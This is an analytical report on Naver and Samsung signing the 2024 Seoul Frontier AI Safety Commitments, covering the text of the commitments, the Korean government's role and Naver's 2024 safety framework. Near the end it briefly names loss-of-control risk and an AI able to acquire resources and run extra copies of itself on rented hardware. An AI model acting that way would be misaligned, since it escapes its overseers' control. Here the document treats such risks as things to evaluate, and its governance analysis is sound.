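# Naver and Samsung as Korean signatories of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

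## What Naver and Samsung signed in May 2024

Naver and Samsung Electronics were the only South Korean companies among the sixteen that first agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("the Commitments" for short), a set of voluntary promises about severe risks from the most capable AI models. The British and South Korean governments announced the Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which they hosted together six months after a first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Every signatory undertook to publish a safety framework: a document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its AI models. Naver published one in June 2024 and a second version in July 2026. Samsung published one in February 2025. (The Seoul AI Business Pledge, which fourteen companies made on 22 May, is a separate and looser document.)

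### The two companies and their models

Naver runs a search engine, with shopping, payment and content businesses around it. The research firm OpenSurvey put Naver's usage rate at 81.6 per cent in December 2025, against 54.5 per cent for ChatGPT, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Naver sets annual revenue record in 2025, largely due to in-house AI* (2026). Naver told investors that AI had produced 55 per cent of the year's growth in advertising revenue. Its 2025 revenue was 12.04 trillion won (about 8.2 billion dollars), including 4.17 trillion from search and 3.69 trillion from shopping, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver CEO brushes off AI project loss as earnings hit record* (2026). Enterprise services, which include renting out AI chips, brought in less than 5 per cent of revenue.

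HyperCLOVA X is Naver's own family of large language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text), centred on Korean. A laboratory at Naver's headquarters does the long-range research, while its subsidiary Naver Cloud develops models for particular industries and sells to businesses, according to the ZDNet Korea reporter 이 (2026), in *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?*. The models vary widely in size. HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B is meant for drones and tactical vehicles; Naver Cloud made it by shrinking an older model of about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) to half that size, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버클라우드, 국방용 경량 AI 모델 공개...드론·전술 차량 실시간 분석*. In the same month, June 2026, 현 (2026), in *[단독]네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*, reported that Naver Cloud was developing a successor with 500 billion parameters. Naver Cloud now also uses training techniques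 and data from Nemotron, the chipmaker Nvidia's family of open models, as 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대*, reported in November.

Samsung Electronics makes memory chips, phones, televisions and household appliances. It unveiled its generative AI family, Samsung Gauss, on 8 November 2023, with one model for language, one for computer code and one for images. Choi and Hwang (2023) reported in *Samsung unveils generative AI Gauss, to be integrated in Galaxy S24* that staff would use Gauss first and devices would get it later. Samsung (2023) also said that it was using Gauss for employee productivity and would add it to products "in the near future". Samsung had shown only this first generation of Gauss when it agreed to the Commitments half a year later.

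Gauss2 followed in November 2024, in three versions. Compact runs on devices with little computing power, Balanced does general work, and Supreme adds a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only the parts of the model that suit the task. Samsung (2024) claimed that Balanced and Supreme matched or beat the leading open-source models on key measures, which is a lower standard than matching the best models of any kind. By then, about 60 per cent of the software developers in its device division were using code.i, a coding assistant that runs on Gauss. In June 2026, after a trial with 2,500 employees, the division gave its staff access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 12일부터 챗GPT·제미나이·클로드 도입...AX 본격화*. Samsung intended to keep improving Gauss alongside the outside services, according to 장 (2026) in *삼성전자, 제미나이·챗GPT 등 외부 AI 업무에 활용*. The name "Gauss 4" has appeared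 in the code of Samsung apps, which TecStudio (2026), in *One UI 9.5 revela pistas de um modelo Gauss 4*, treats as a sign of internal testing, but Samsung had not announced such a model.

### The eight paragraphs

Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the home countries of the others: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Zhipu.ai (China), and Naver and Samsung (South Korea). All sixteen agreed to the same text of about a thousand words. AGORA has an archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

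The text opens with a list of current best practices that the companies say they will follow, including red-teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to tell whether a picture or recording came from an AI system. The main promises follow in eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". Throughout the text, companies "will" do some things and "should" do others, so leaving out a "should" is a lesser breach than leaving out a "will".

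Outcome 1, which covers paragraphs I to V, is about managing risk. Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their models across the lifecycle. They firmly commit to doing this before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". They should consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work, along with the results of outside evaluations, including any by their home governments. Testing a finished model once, just before release, would meet only part of this commitment.

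Paragraph II covers thresholds, and most of the other commitments depend on it. Companies will set in advance the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and will check whether a model has crossed one or is getting close. They should also explain how they chose the levels, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". They can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

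Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, set a threshold for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The wording appears in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that studies how to evaluate dangerous AI capabilities. People may disagree about what counts as "significantly", but an evaluator could at least design a test for this threshold, whereas a promise to watch for "serious harm to society" would give the evaluator nothing to measure.

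Under Paragraph III, companies explain how they will choose and implement mitigations, the measures that keep risk under the threshold. The text's two examples are changing how the system behaves and protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The promise in paragraph IV drew most of the attention in May 2024. Companies commit to set out in advance what they will do when a model's risks reach a threshold, and to continue developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitment is strong, but it is weakened by letting the company itself make the judgement. Halting deployment and halting development are also separate promises, because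 a company can withhold a finished model from the public while building a more dangerous one. Of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's policies had conditions for halting deployment but not development.

In Paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four commitments, including regular checks on whether their mitigations are still sufficient. This is the hardest of the five commitments to test from outside, because the text sets no amount or schedule.

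Outcome 2 consists only of paragraph VI, which commits companies to keep to the first five paragraphs by building internal accountability. This involves assigning roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources", and keeping the arrangement under review. A framework partly meets this commitment if it names a committee and describes its powers, but not if it only states that the company takes safety seriously.

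Outcome 3 is transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies publish how they are carrying out paragraphs I to VI, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Again, the company makes that judgment. It should still share what it withholds from the public with trusted parties such as its home government, defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For Naver and Samsung, that is the South Korean government. A lack of published test results therefore does not by itself prove a breach, because the company may have shown them to officials in private.

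Under paragraph VIII, companies commit to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company that consults nobody can therefore satisfy the paragraph by saying so, but not by leaving the subject out.

### Scope, deadline and changes of approach

The Commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The text doesn't list these models, set a minimum amount of computing power or name anyone to decide doubtful cases. Because the standard is relative, a model that meets it one year may fall well short the next without having changed.

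Taken literally, this exempts a company with weaker models from paragraphs I to V, which would have nothing to apply to. (Whether any Naver or Samsung model has met the definition is in dispute.) The argument is harder to extend to the duty to publish, because the undertaking to produce a framework covers "the above organisations", all sixteen, without exception. The hosts also understood it that way. According to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), companies that had not already done so "will each publish safety frameworks". A signatory without a frontier model could reply that the framework is meant to demonstrate the responsible handling of frontier models and that it has none to handle, but it is then difficult to see what it promised by signing.

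Each company had promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit in the series, the AI Action Summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. Many large firms already had AI ethics principles on privacy, fairness and transparency, but republishing them would not fulfil this promise. For example, METR's index of published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records that IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for managing severe risks.

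The text never defines "severe", but companies' policies partly show how the term is interpreted in practice. In the policies that METR compared, the most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A company could reasonably choose other dangers if they were comparably serious.

In the third provision, the signatories reserved the right to change their approach to any of the three outcomes because the science was still developing. In return, they promised to be open about changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". A company can therefore replace or even weaken its framework without breaking this particular promise, as long as it publicly explains what it changed and why. Replacing the framework without an explanation breaks the promise, even if the new version is stricter.

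### Voluntary, with no enforcer

The Commitments are voluntary. The text names nobody to enforce them, assigns no institution to collect the frameworks or judge their quality, and sets no penalty for missing a deadline. For *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". There was already some reason to doubt that voluntary agreements would be kept. Four developers had agreed around the Bletchley summit to open their models to the British AI Safety Institute before release, but three had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

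Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Commitments in the UK government release but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop called them "a classic case of empty promises" in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) and blamed the vagueness of the principles. The lack of enforcement seems a bigger problem than vagueness. Paragraphs II and IV are specific enough for any reader to see whether a company has written down a threshold and a rule for stopping, but no one can make the company write them.

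Four more companies joined shortly before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dates the addition to 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named the four as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR still listed six of the twenty as having published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

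### A checklist

Anyone can compare a company's framework with the Commitments by asking one question for each paragraph.

- Paragraph I, risk assessment: does the company assess its models before deployment and at other stages of their life, and does it consider outside evaluations?
- Paragraph II, thresholds: has it fixed levels of intolerable risk that someone could check, with an explanation and specific examples?
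- Paragraph III, mitigations: does it explain which measures will keep risk below those levels, including security for unreleased weights?
- Paragraph IV, stopping: does it commit to a procedure for a model that reaches a threshold, and to neither developing nor deploying the model if mitigation fails?
- Paragraph V, investment: does it undertake to keep improving its methods and rechecking its mitigations?
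- Paragraph VI, accountability: who inside the company is responsible, and with what resources?
- Paragraph VII, transparency: does it publish how it has carried out the first six paragraphs, and share with its home government what it cannot publish?
- Paragraph VIII, outsiders: does it explain what part, if any, people outside the company play in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it?

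## How the Korean government brought domestic firms into the Seoul pledges

Britain seems to have picked Naver and Samsung before South Korea did. On 29 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley summit, Ha Jung-woo, who ran Naver's AI centre, wrote on Facebook that he would attend at the British government's invitation. He said the only Korean invitees were the government, Samsung Electronics and Naver. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver and Samsung to Attend UK AI Summit with Government Next Month* and The Korea Times (2023) both relied on this post, so Ha is the only source for their claim about the invitations. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists about forty companies and industry bodies as confirmed attendees, and Naver and Samsung are the only Korean ones.

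Samsung sent Cheun Kyung-whoon, the head of its research arm, and the Korean government sent Lee Jong-ho, the minister of science and ICT. According to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Naver to attend AI Safety Summit in UK this week*, Ha said the invitation recognised Naver's "global-level AI technology and ethical capabilities", and he promised to speak up so that Korea could lead in the international debate on AI safety.

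### From guest to co-host

South Korea left Bletchley as co-host of the next summit, which the organisers then planned as a small virtual meeting six months later. A week after Bletchley, the Ministry of Science and ICT published *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance at the first AI* (2023). The ministry wanted Korea to lead the international discussion of AI norms together with Britain. Its delegates had also told other governments that Korea favoured minimal regulation, to avoid holding back the industry. The ministry's only promise about companies was "extensive consultations with the private sector" as it made policy. It listed Elon Musk and Sam Altman among the people at Bletchley, but not Ha or Cheun.

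Those consultations may be where the ministry first raised the idea of a pledge with Korean firms. If so, it did not report it.

By May 2024 the government was talking about the summit largely in terms of national standing. *Presidential Office*, The Asia Business Daily's report on a 20 May briefing, described the summit in its headline as laying the foundation for Korea's leap into the "AI G3", the top three AI nations. The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) described the summit as an event where countries would compete to lead the discussion of international rules.

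At the same briefing, the presidential office named Samsung and Naver among the companies that would join the heads of government. An official said China would be absent from that session because the hosts had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended Bletchley, The Asia Business Daily reported. The official was talking about countries, but the same rule, if applied to companies, would have favoured Naver and Samsung over every other Korean firm.

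### What the heads of Samsung and Naver said

President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired the leaders' session by video on the evening of 21 May. Eleven private-sector organisations took part, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Samsung and Naver, according to *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (Jie, 2024). Yoon used his opening remarks to widen the agenda from safety to innovation and inclusivity, and he announced that Korea would set up its own AI Safety Institute. In the official translation, *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he thanks the company leaders for their contribution but does not mention the Commitments that his government and Britain's announced the same day.

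Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, spoke in general terms. He called for a worldwide conversation about "minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits of AI", and said that Samsung would work with others on international standards and on safe, inclusive and sustainable technology. He also wanted Samsung's AI products to reach all corners of society (진, 2024, *Samsung to prioritize safe and inclusive AI, says Lee Jae-yong*). Misuse is one of the dangers the Commitments address, but press accounts of the speech include no example of a severe risk and no promise to hold back a model.

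Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, argued that AI narrows people's choices because it usually gives one answer straight away, whereas a search engine returns many results for the user to pick from. He said this affects children and teenagers most. If a few AI systems come to dominate, he argued, people will know history and culture only through those systems' answers. He therefore wanted many models that reflect different regions and points of view, and said Naver would help other countries obtain their own "sovereign AI". *Why Naver, Nvidia are teaming up for 'sovereign AI'* (Jie, 2024) defines the term as a nation's ability to build AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks.

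This is a real worry, and Naver's press release of 22 May presented it as a fundamental part of AI safety. But the Commitments address severe risks, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon, and a Korean model that knows Korean history well does nothing to prevent that. If anything, Lee's remedy works slightly against the Commitments' purpose, because more developers of powerful models would mean more companies that each have to control severe risks.

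In the same release, Naver promised to publish its AI Safety Framework the following month and tied it to the company's existing AI ethics principles. The release does not mention the Commitments, which Naver had joined the day before. The UK government's announcement includes endorsements from thirteen of the sixteen signatories, but none from Naver, Samsung or Mistral AI. This may only reflect how quickly their press offices responded. Still, neither Korean company left much on record at the time of signing about the specific promises it was making.

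### The pledge of 22 May

The Korean government's role was much clearer the next day. At the AI Global Forum, held at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul, Lee Jong-ho and company representatives announced the Business Pledge, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*. Lee called it a voluntary commitment to "responsible AI development and benefit-sharing", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo said safety was crucial to lasting in the global market.

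Six of the fourteen companies that first signed the Business Pledge were Korean: Samsung, Naver, the messaging company Kakao, the telecoms operators KT and SK Telecom, and LG AI Research. Eight of the signatories had also agreed to the Commitments a day earlier: Naver, Samsung, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cisco joined the Business Pledge in August.

The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) follows the three themes Yoon had set. On safety, companies promise to conduct research, manage risks internally, cooperate with AI safety institutes, and work on watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content. On innovation, they promise to keep investing in advanced AI, work with small firms and start-ups, and train specialists. On inclusion, they promise services that help socially vulnerable people and respect regional cultures.

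| | The Commitments | The Business Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced it | The British and Korean governments, 21 May 2024 | Korea's science minister with the companies, 22 May 2024 |
| Original signatories | Sixteen | Fourteen |
| Korean signatories | Naver, Samsung | Naver, Samsung, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, SK Telecom |
| AI covered | Frontier AI only | AI in general |
| Thresholds | Companies fix levels of intolerable risk in advance | None |
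| Promise to halt | No development or deployment if a company cannot keep risk below its thresholds | None |
| Document to publish | A safety framework on severe risks | None |
| Deadline | The Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
| Safety incidents | No specific promise | Companies monitor and respond to them |
| Help for start-ups, training of specialists | None | Yes, with examples |

The Business Pledge comes closest to the Commitments in its promise of "robust internal governance and risk management policies". Under these policies, a company identifies risks, uses the results of its own evaluations in its work on the model, and considers outside evaluations where appropriate. If Kakao tested a new model and found that it gave real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the Business Pledge would require Kakao to take the finding into account. But the pledge sets no limit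 on how much help is acceptable, so Kakao could release the model anyway without breaking any definite term. A signatory of the Commitments would have to set that limit beforehand and abandon the model if it could not bring the risk back below it.

A critic probably could not hold LG or Kakao to thresholds on the basis of the Business Pledge, even though it recognises the Commitments by name and has companies "work to ensure responsible AI development in line with these initiatives". The same sentence also covers a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process and a UN General Assembly resolution, and a company can work in line with all of these without adopting the particular duties in any of them.

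The Business Pledge is stronger than the Commitments in two respects. It covers a company's AI in general, so a signatory can't avoid it by saying that it has no frontier model, and it includes an explicit promise on safety incidents, which the Commitments lack. But it is much easier to check whether a company has kept the Commitments, because they call for a particular document by a particular date. The difference matters for Samsung, which later credited its safety framework to the Business Pledge.

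### How Naver and Samsung came to sign the stricter text

There seems to be no public account, in Korean or English, of who asked Naver and Samsung to join the Commitments, when, or how the companies responded. The two governments described their own role differently in the joint announcement. The British wording is that Britain and Korea "have secured commitment" from sixteen companies, which implies that the governments persuaded them. Lee Jong-ho's statement credits the companies with establishing the Commitments "in collaboration with" the two governments, which suggests they were closer to co-authors.

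Britain may have led on the Commitments and left the Business Pledge to Korea. The British government published the official text of the Commitments, and *Global tech giants pledge safety commitments at AI summit in Seoul* (Kim, 2024), a Korean newspaper report, attributes the list of companies and the details to a British statement. Publicity for the Business Pledge centred on the Korean science minister. However, publicity is weak evidence of who negotiated each agreement.

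According to the attendance lists, fourteen of the sixteen original signatories had been at the Bletchley summit; only G42 and Zhipu.ai had not. The most likely explanation for the choice of Naver and Samsung is therefore that the hosts started with the companies they already knew and kept Britain's choices from October 2023. Korean officials may have recommended the two firms to Britain in the first place, but no evidence of this has emerged.

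Attending the Bletchley summit was not enough by itself, since Alibaba, Nvidia, Salesforce and Tencent had all attended and none of them signed in May 2024. Nor does attendance there fully explain why other Korean companies did not sign. Kakao and KT are not on the British government's list of participants in Seoul, so their absence from the Commitments is not surprising. Fourteen of the seventeen companies on that list signed, and the three that did not were LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Tencent. The two Korean firms also sat in the ministers' session on 22 May, as The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* reported, so the science ministry would have had no trouble reaching them.

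LG may not have been asked to sign the Commitments, or it may have found the promise to halt too strong or been unable to get approval in time. LG's own account of the summit covers the Business Pledge and a planned online course on AI ethics with UNESCO but does not mention the Commitments (LG, 2024). A general dislike of voluntary agreements is unlikely to be the reason, because two weeks later LG AI Research (2024) told a US senator that it was delighted to join an industry accord against deceptive AI in elections. Its chief scientist had also sat on the forum's safety panel, which covered subjects including existential threats from advanced AI.

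There is also no sign that the government offered Naver or Samsung anything for signing, such as money, contracts or gentler regulation. Korean companies had a reason to show that voluntary measures could work, because the AI Basic Act, the country's framework law on AI, was not yet in force, but that reason applied equally to LG and SK Telecom.

### Standing, business and concern about risk

The Korean government plainly wanted the summit to raise the country's standing. Domestic companies were part of its case, which a list of signatories without a Korean name would have undercut. In his *Opening Remarks* (2024), the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, told the forum that Korea was well placed to help shape global rules because it produced both AI software and hardware and had "a robust indigenous AI ecosystem". The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial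 Statement' Adopted* reported that Lee Jong-ho spoke afterwards of a "Seoul Effect" and of the leadership Korea had gained by hosting.

That motive explains the Business Pledge better than it explains the Commitments. Four more Korean companies signed the Pledge the day after the Commitments, which were stricter. The government either did not press these companies to join the Commitments or failed to persuade them.

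Naver also had a commercial reason to care about its standing. About a month after the summit, its executives met Nvidia's in California, mainly to discuss sovereign AI. Naver was offering to help other countries build models, and those countries would presumably prefer a supplier with a reputation for safety. Its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, made the same connection in a speech that year, saying that Naver had a safety framework to guide it and could offer "a new alternative to other countries" that wanted an AI industry, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek. In February 2025, Naver was still describing itself as a key participant in all three summits.

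None of this rules out sincere concern, since a company can worry about a danger and also see that being known for worrying is good for sales. The best evidence that Naver took the subject seriously is that it published its framework within four weeks of signing, when it had almost nine months before the Paris deadline. But Lee Hae-jin announced the framework at the summit itself, so Naver had presumably begun writing it before signing, and the Commitments may have had little to do with its existence.

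Samsung's reasons are much harder to determine. Judging by its chairman's speech, the company had no comparable plan to sell AI models to foreign governments. It did not publish a framework until February 2025. Its statements in Seoul are consistent with concern about misuse, a wish to help write international standards for its devices, or simple courtesy to the government hosting the summit.

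## Naver's AI Safety Framework of 2024

Naver published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024 on its technology channel, Channel TECH. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* described it as the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. The framework is nine pages long, including the cover and contents, and has two instruments. The "risk assessment scale" sets out when Naver checks whether people could lose control of AI systems, and the "risk assessment matrix" sets out how it handles systems that people could misuse. Naver now calls the 2024 framework "ASF Beta" to distinguish it from the July 2026 version.

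### Which text is the original?

The English copy of Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) on the company's website is dated 17 June 2024, but its cover names an "AI Safety Center" as the document's manager. Naver founded that centre only in March 2026, according to its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026). The Korean copy names the same manager. Naver must therefore have produced or edited both files in 2026 or later, so neither is a reliable source for the June 2024 wording unless checked against an older copy.

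The oldest full English version still online appears to be a post of 7 August 2024 on Naver's Clova blog (Naver, 2024), which METR linked to as Naver's framework in March 2025. The post matches the current English copy almost word for word, except that it names no manager and lacks the closing part, "Looking Ahead", on Naver's plans. The English wording of the two instruments and the governance structure therefore dates from August 2024 or earlier. "Looking Ahead" could be a later addition, but its first plan, to develop "sovereign AI" with other countries and identify the risks particular to each culture, also appears in Naver's press release of 17 June 2024.

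The Korean and English texts differ on two important points: whether quarterly evaluation is a rule or a goal, and what kind of system Naver would open only to authorised users. The June 2024 press release agrees with the Korean text on both points, and the Korean text is probably closer to what Naver first published.

### The scale for loss-of-control risk

The English text defines loss-of-control risk as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". The Korean text defines it a little more plainly as a grave risk that people will be unable to influence AI systems in the future, and excludes today's automation. In the Korean text, Naver adds that this risk does not rise steadily as performance improves, although some people think it could appear once systems become advanced enough. Naver intends to use the scale to monitor for that possibility.

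It sorts AI into three levels of technology:

- Hyperscale AI is the lowest level. The English text does not define it further, and its table gives the evaluation cycle as "Non-existent".
- Frontier AI is the most capable AI that exists now or will exist in the near future. Naver evaluates it every three months, and also whenever performance rises sixfold.
- Future AI has yet to arrive. Naver will decide how often to evaluate it when its capabilities are clearer.

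Naver does not state which level HyperCLOVA X belongs to, though under the English table the level determines whether the model needs evaluating at all. In a single sentence of a post of 19 August 2024, Naver (2024) called HyperCLOVA X both "a frontier AI model" and the world's third hyperscale generative model, which leaves its level unclear. The Korean table has no column for hyperscale AI, so it neither explicitly exempts such models nor gives an evaluation cycle for them.

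Naver's promise to evaluate its AI systems every three months is weaker in English than in Korean. In English, Naver writes that "our goal is to have AI systems evaluated quarterly". In Korean, it sets a three-month cycle and states that it ordinarily evaluates every three months. The press release states this just as flatly. Skipping a quarter would therefore miss a goal under the English text but depart from stated practice under the Korean. The English is stronger on the extra evaluation after a sixfold increase, which Naver says it "will" do, whereas in Korean it says only that it intends to.

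### What counts as a sixfold increase

Performance has no natural unit, and a model that answers 20 per cent of a test's questions correctly cannot do six times better on it. Naver addresses this by noting that larger models usually perform better, so the amount of computing used in training can serve as an indicator of performance.

There is a standard way to estimate that amount. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) gives it as

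compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where compute is the number of arithmetic operations and tokens are the short pieces of text that a model trains on. The 6 in the formula has nothing to do with Naver's sixfold trigger. It arises because training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The estimate is rough. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), notes that this kind of rule leaves out details of a model's architecture but captures the main trade-off: a bigger model and more training text compete for the same budget.

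Take two hypothetical models, neither of them Naver's. The older one has 30 billion parameters and trained on 5 trillion tokens:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ operations

Its successor has 60 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (60 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations

The successor has twice the parameters and was trained on three times as many tokens, so its training took six times as much computing, and Naver would have to evaluate it before the end of the quarter. If it had been trained on 12 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, training would have taken 4.8 times as much computing, and Naver could wait until the end of the quarter to evaluate it.

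The Korean text measures the increase against what existed "before", which could mean the previous model or the last one Naver evaluated. Suppose Naver trained three models, each with five times the compute of the one before, and evaluated only the first. None would set off the trigger if compared with its predecessor, but the third would if compared with the last evaluated model, because it used 25 times as much compute. This ambiguity matters little if Naver keeps to its quarterly evaluations, which would cover any model the trigger misses. It matters more if those evaluations slip, because only the trigger would then prompt an evaluation.

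Compute also misses several ways a model can improve. Naver could retrain the 30-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens from better sources, and the estimate would not change. It could also give a finished model a web browser or the ability to run its own code, which requires no new training but might make the model much more useful to an attacker.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, is a harder case. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model is trained on 5 trillion tokens produced by the 60-billion-parameter model above. By the formula, its training took 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about a quarter of what the older 30-billion-parameter model took. It might still be the better of the two, because it inherits some of what the 60-billion-parameter model learned. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's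 Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines count the computing used to train the original model as well as that used for the distillation. Naver's framework has no rule on distillation.

Compute is one of the few things a developer can know about a model before training it, and the framework says only that it "can" serve as an indicator. Naver remains free to call an early evaluation for another reason.

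Naver's two numbers had appeared together a month earlier in the *Frontier Safety Framework* of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced this policy on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models for every sixfold rise in "effective compute" and every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Naver does not credit DeepMind, and the match may be a coincidence, but that seems unlikely.

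If Naver did borrow the numbers, it left out the parts of DeepMind's framework that explained them. DeepMind measured the sixfold increase in effective compute, which includes progress in algorithms, so a better training method counts towards it. DeepMind also defined dangerous levels of capability and planned tests that a model would "pass" while it was still at least a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, away from one of them. The interval was meant to prevent a model from reaching a dangerous level between two rounds of testing. Naver doesn't define such levels, so nobody can tell whether evaluating at every sixfold increase is often enough. DeepMind's version was also criticised, including in a response on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

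### The matrix for misuse risk

The matrix sorts AI systems by purpose (general or special) and need for safety guardrails (low or high), not by compute.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Low risk. Deploy the system and monitor it afterwards. | Risk identified. Withhold deployment until additional safety measures are in place. |
| Special purpose | Risk identified. Open the system only to authorised users. | High risk. Do not deploy. |

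The English text gives "biochemical weaponization" as its example of a special use. This makes no sense in the bottom-left cell, where Naver would be offering a weapons system to authorised users. The Korean text's example is the development of biochemical substances, and the press release uses "biochemical material development". Naver evidently meant a legitimate but dangerous field, and the English text misstates this.

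Hypothetical examples illustrate the cells. A shoe-shopping assistant would go in the top left, and Naver would release it and watch for problems. A general chatbot that, in testing, gave real help to a would-be poisoner would go in the top right, and Naver would fix the fault before releasing it. A tool for pharmaceutical chemists might go in the bottom left, available only to laboratories that Naver had approved. If that tool would also design nerve agents on request, it would go in the bottom right, and Naver should not release it.

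Naver describes two ways to reduce the risk. It keeps special-use capabilities out of general-purpose systems, so that the public chatbot cannot also serve as the chemists' tool. Where a system needs guardrails, Naver adds technical and policy measures and deploys the system only once these have sufficiently reduced the risk. It continues to monitor the system after release.

"Do not deploy" is the firmest rule in the document, but Naver expects to use it rarely if ever, and introduces the bottom-right case with the words "in theory". The press release softens the rule further by making it temporary. Naver withholds any system that needs extensive safety measures, whatever its purpose, until it has reduced the risk. The matrix has no rule on whether a system can move from the high column to the low one after Naver improves its guardrails. The Commitments would allow that, so an absolute ban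 would go further than Naver had promised in May.

Telling the columns apart is a bigger difficulty, because Naver gives no test for a "high" need for guardrails. In the English text, its teams "calculate the probability of risks", which suggests numbers, but the text doesn't specify what probability would be too high. In the Korean text, the teams assess only whether a risk could arise.

The reason may be the Korean definition of misuse risk, which includes a phrase missing from the English, that the risk exists regardless of how technically advanced the AI system is. If that were true, a company would have little reason to set capability levels for misuse and could sort systems by purpose instead. But it seems wrong for the most severe cases. Although a weak model can write a scam email, only a strong one could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Under Naver's matrix, a general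 chatbot that became much better at biology would stay in the same row, and it would change column only if someone at Naver judged that it now needed more guardrails.

### Compared with the Commitments

Neither language version of Naver's framework mentions the Commitments, but Naver met their basic requirements by publishing a framework that addresses severe risks. Naver identified loss of control as a risk from the start, whereas DeepMind's first framework left the danger of AI systems acting against people for future versions.

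The largest gap is under paragraph II, on thresholds. Naver never identifies a result that would be intolerable. "Severe disempowerment of the human species" is a catastrophe, and a company needs a warning sign well before it. The sixfold increase determines when Naver examines a model, not how much danger is too much. By contrast, one of DeepMind's levels describes a model that can acquire resources on its own and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. Naver's framework also lacks the explanation, the specific examples of intolerable situations and the advice from the home government that should accompany thresholds.

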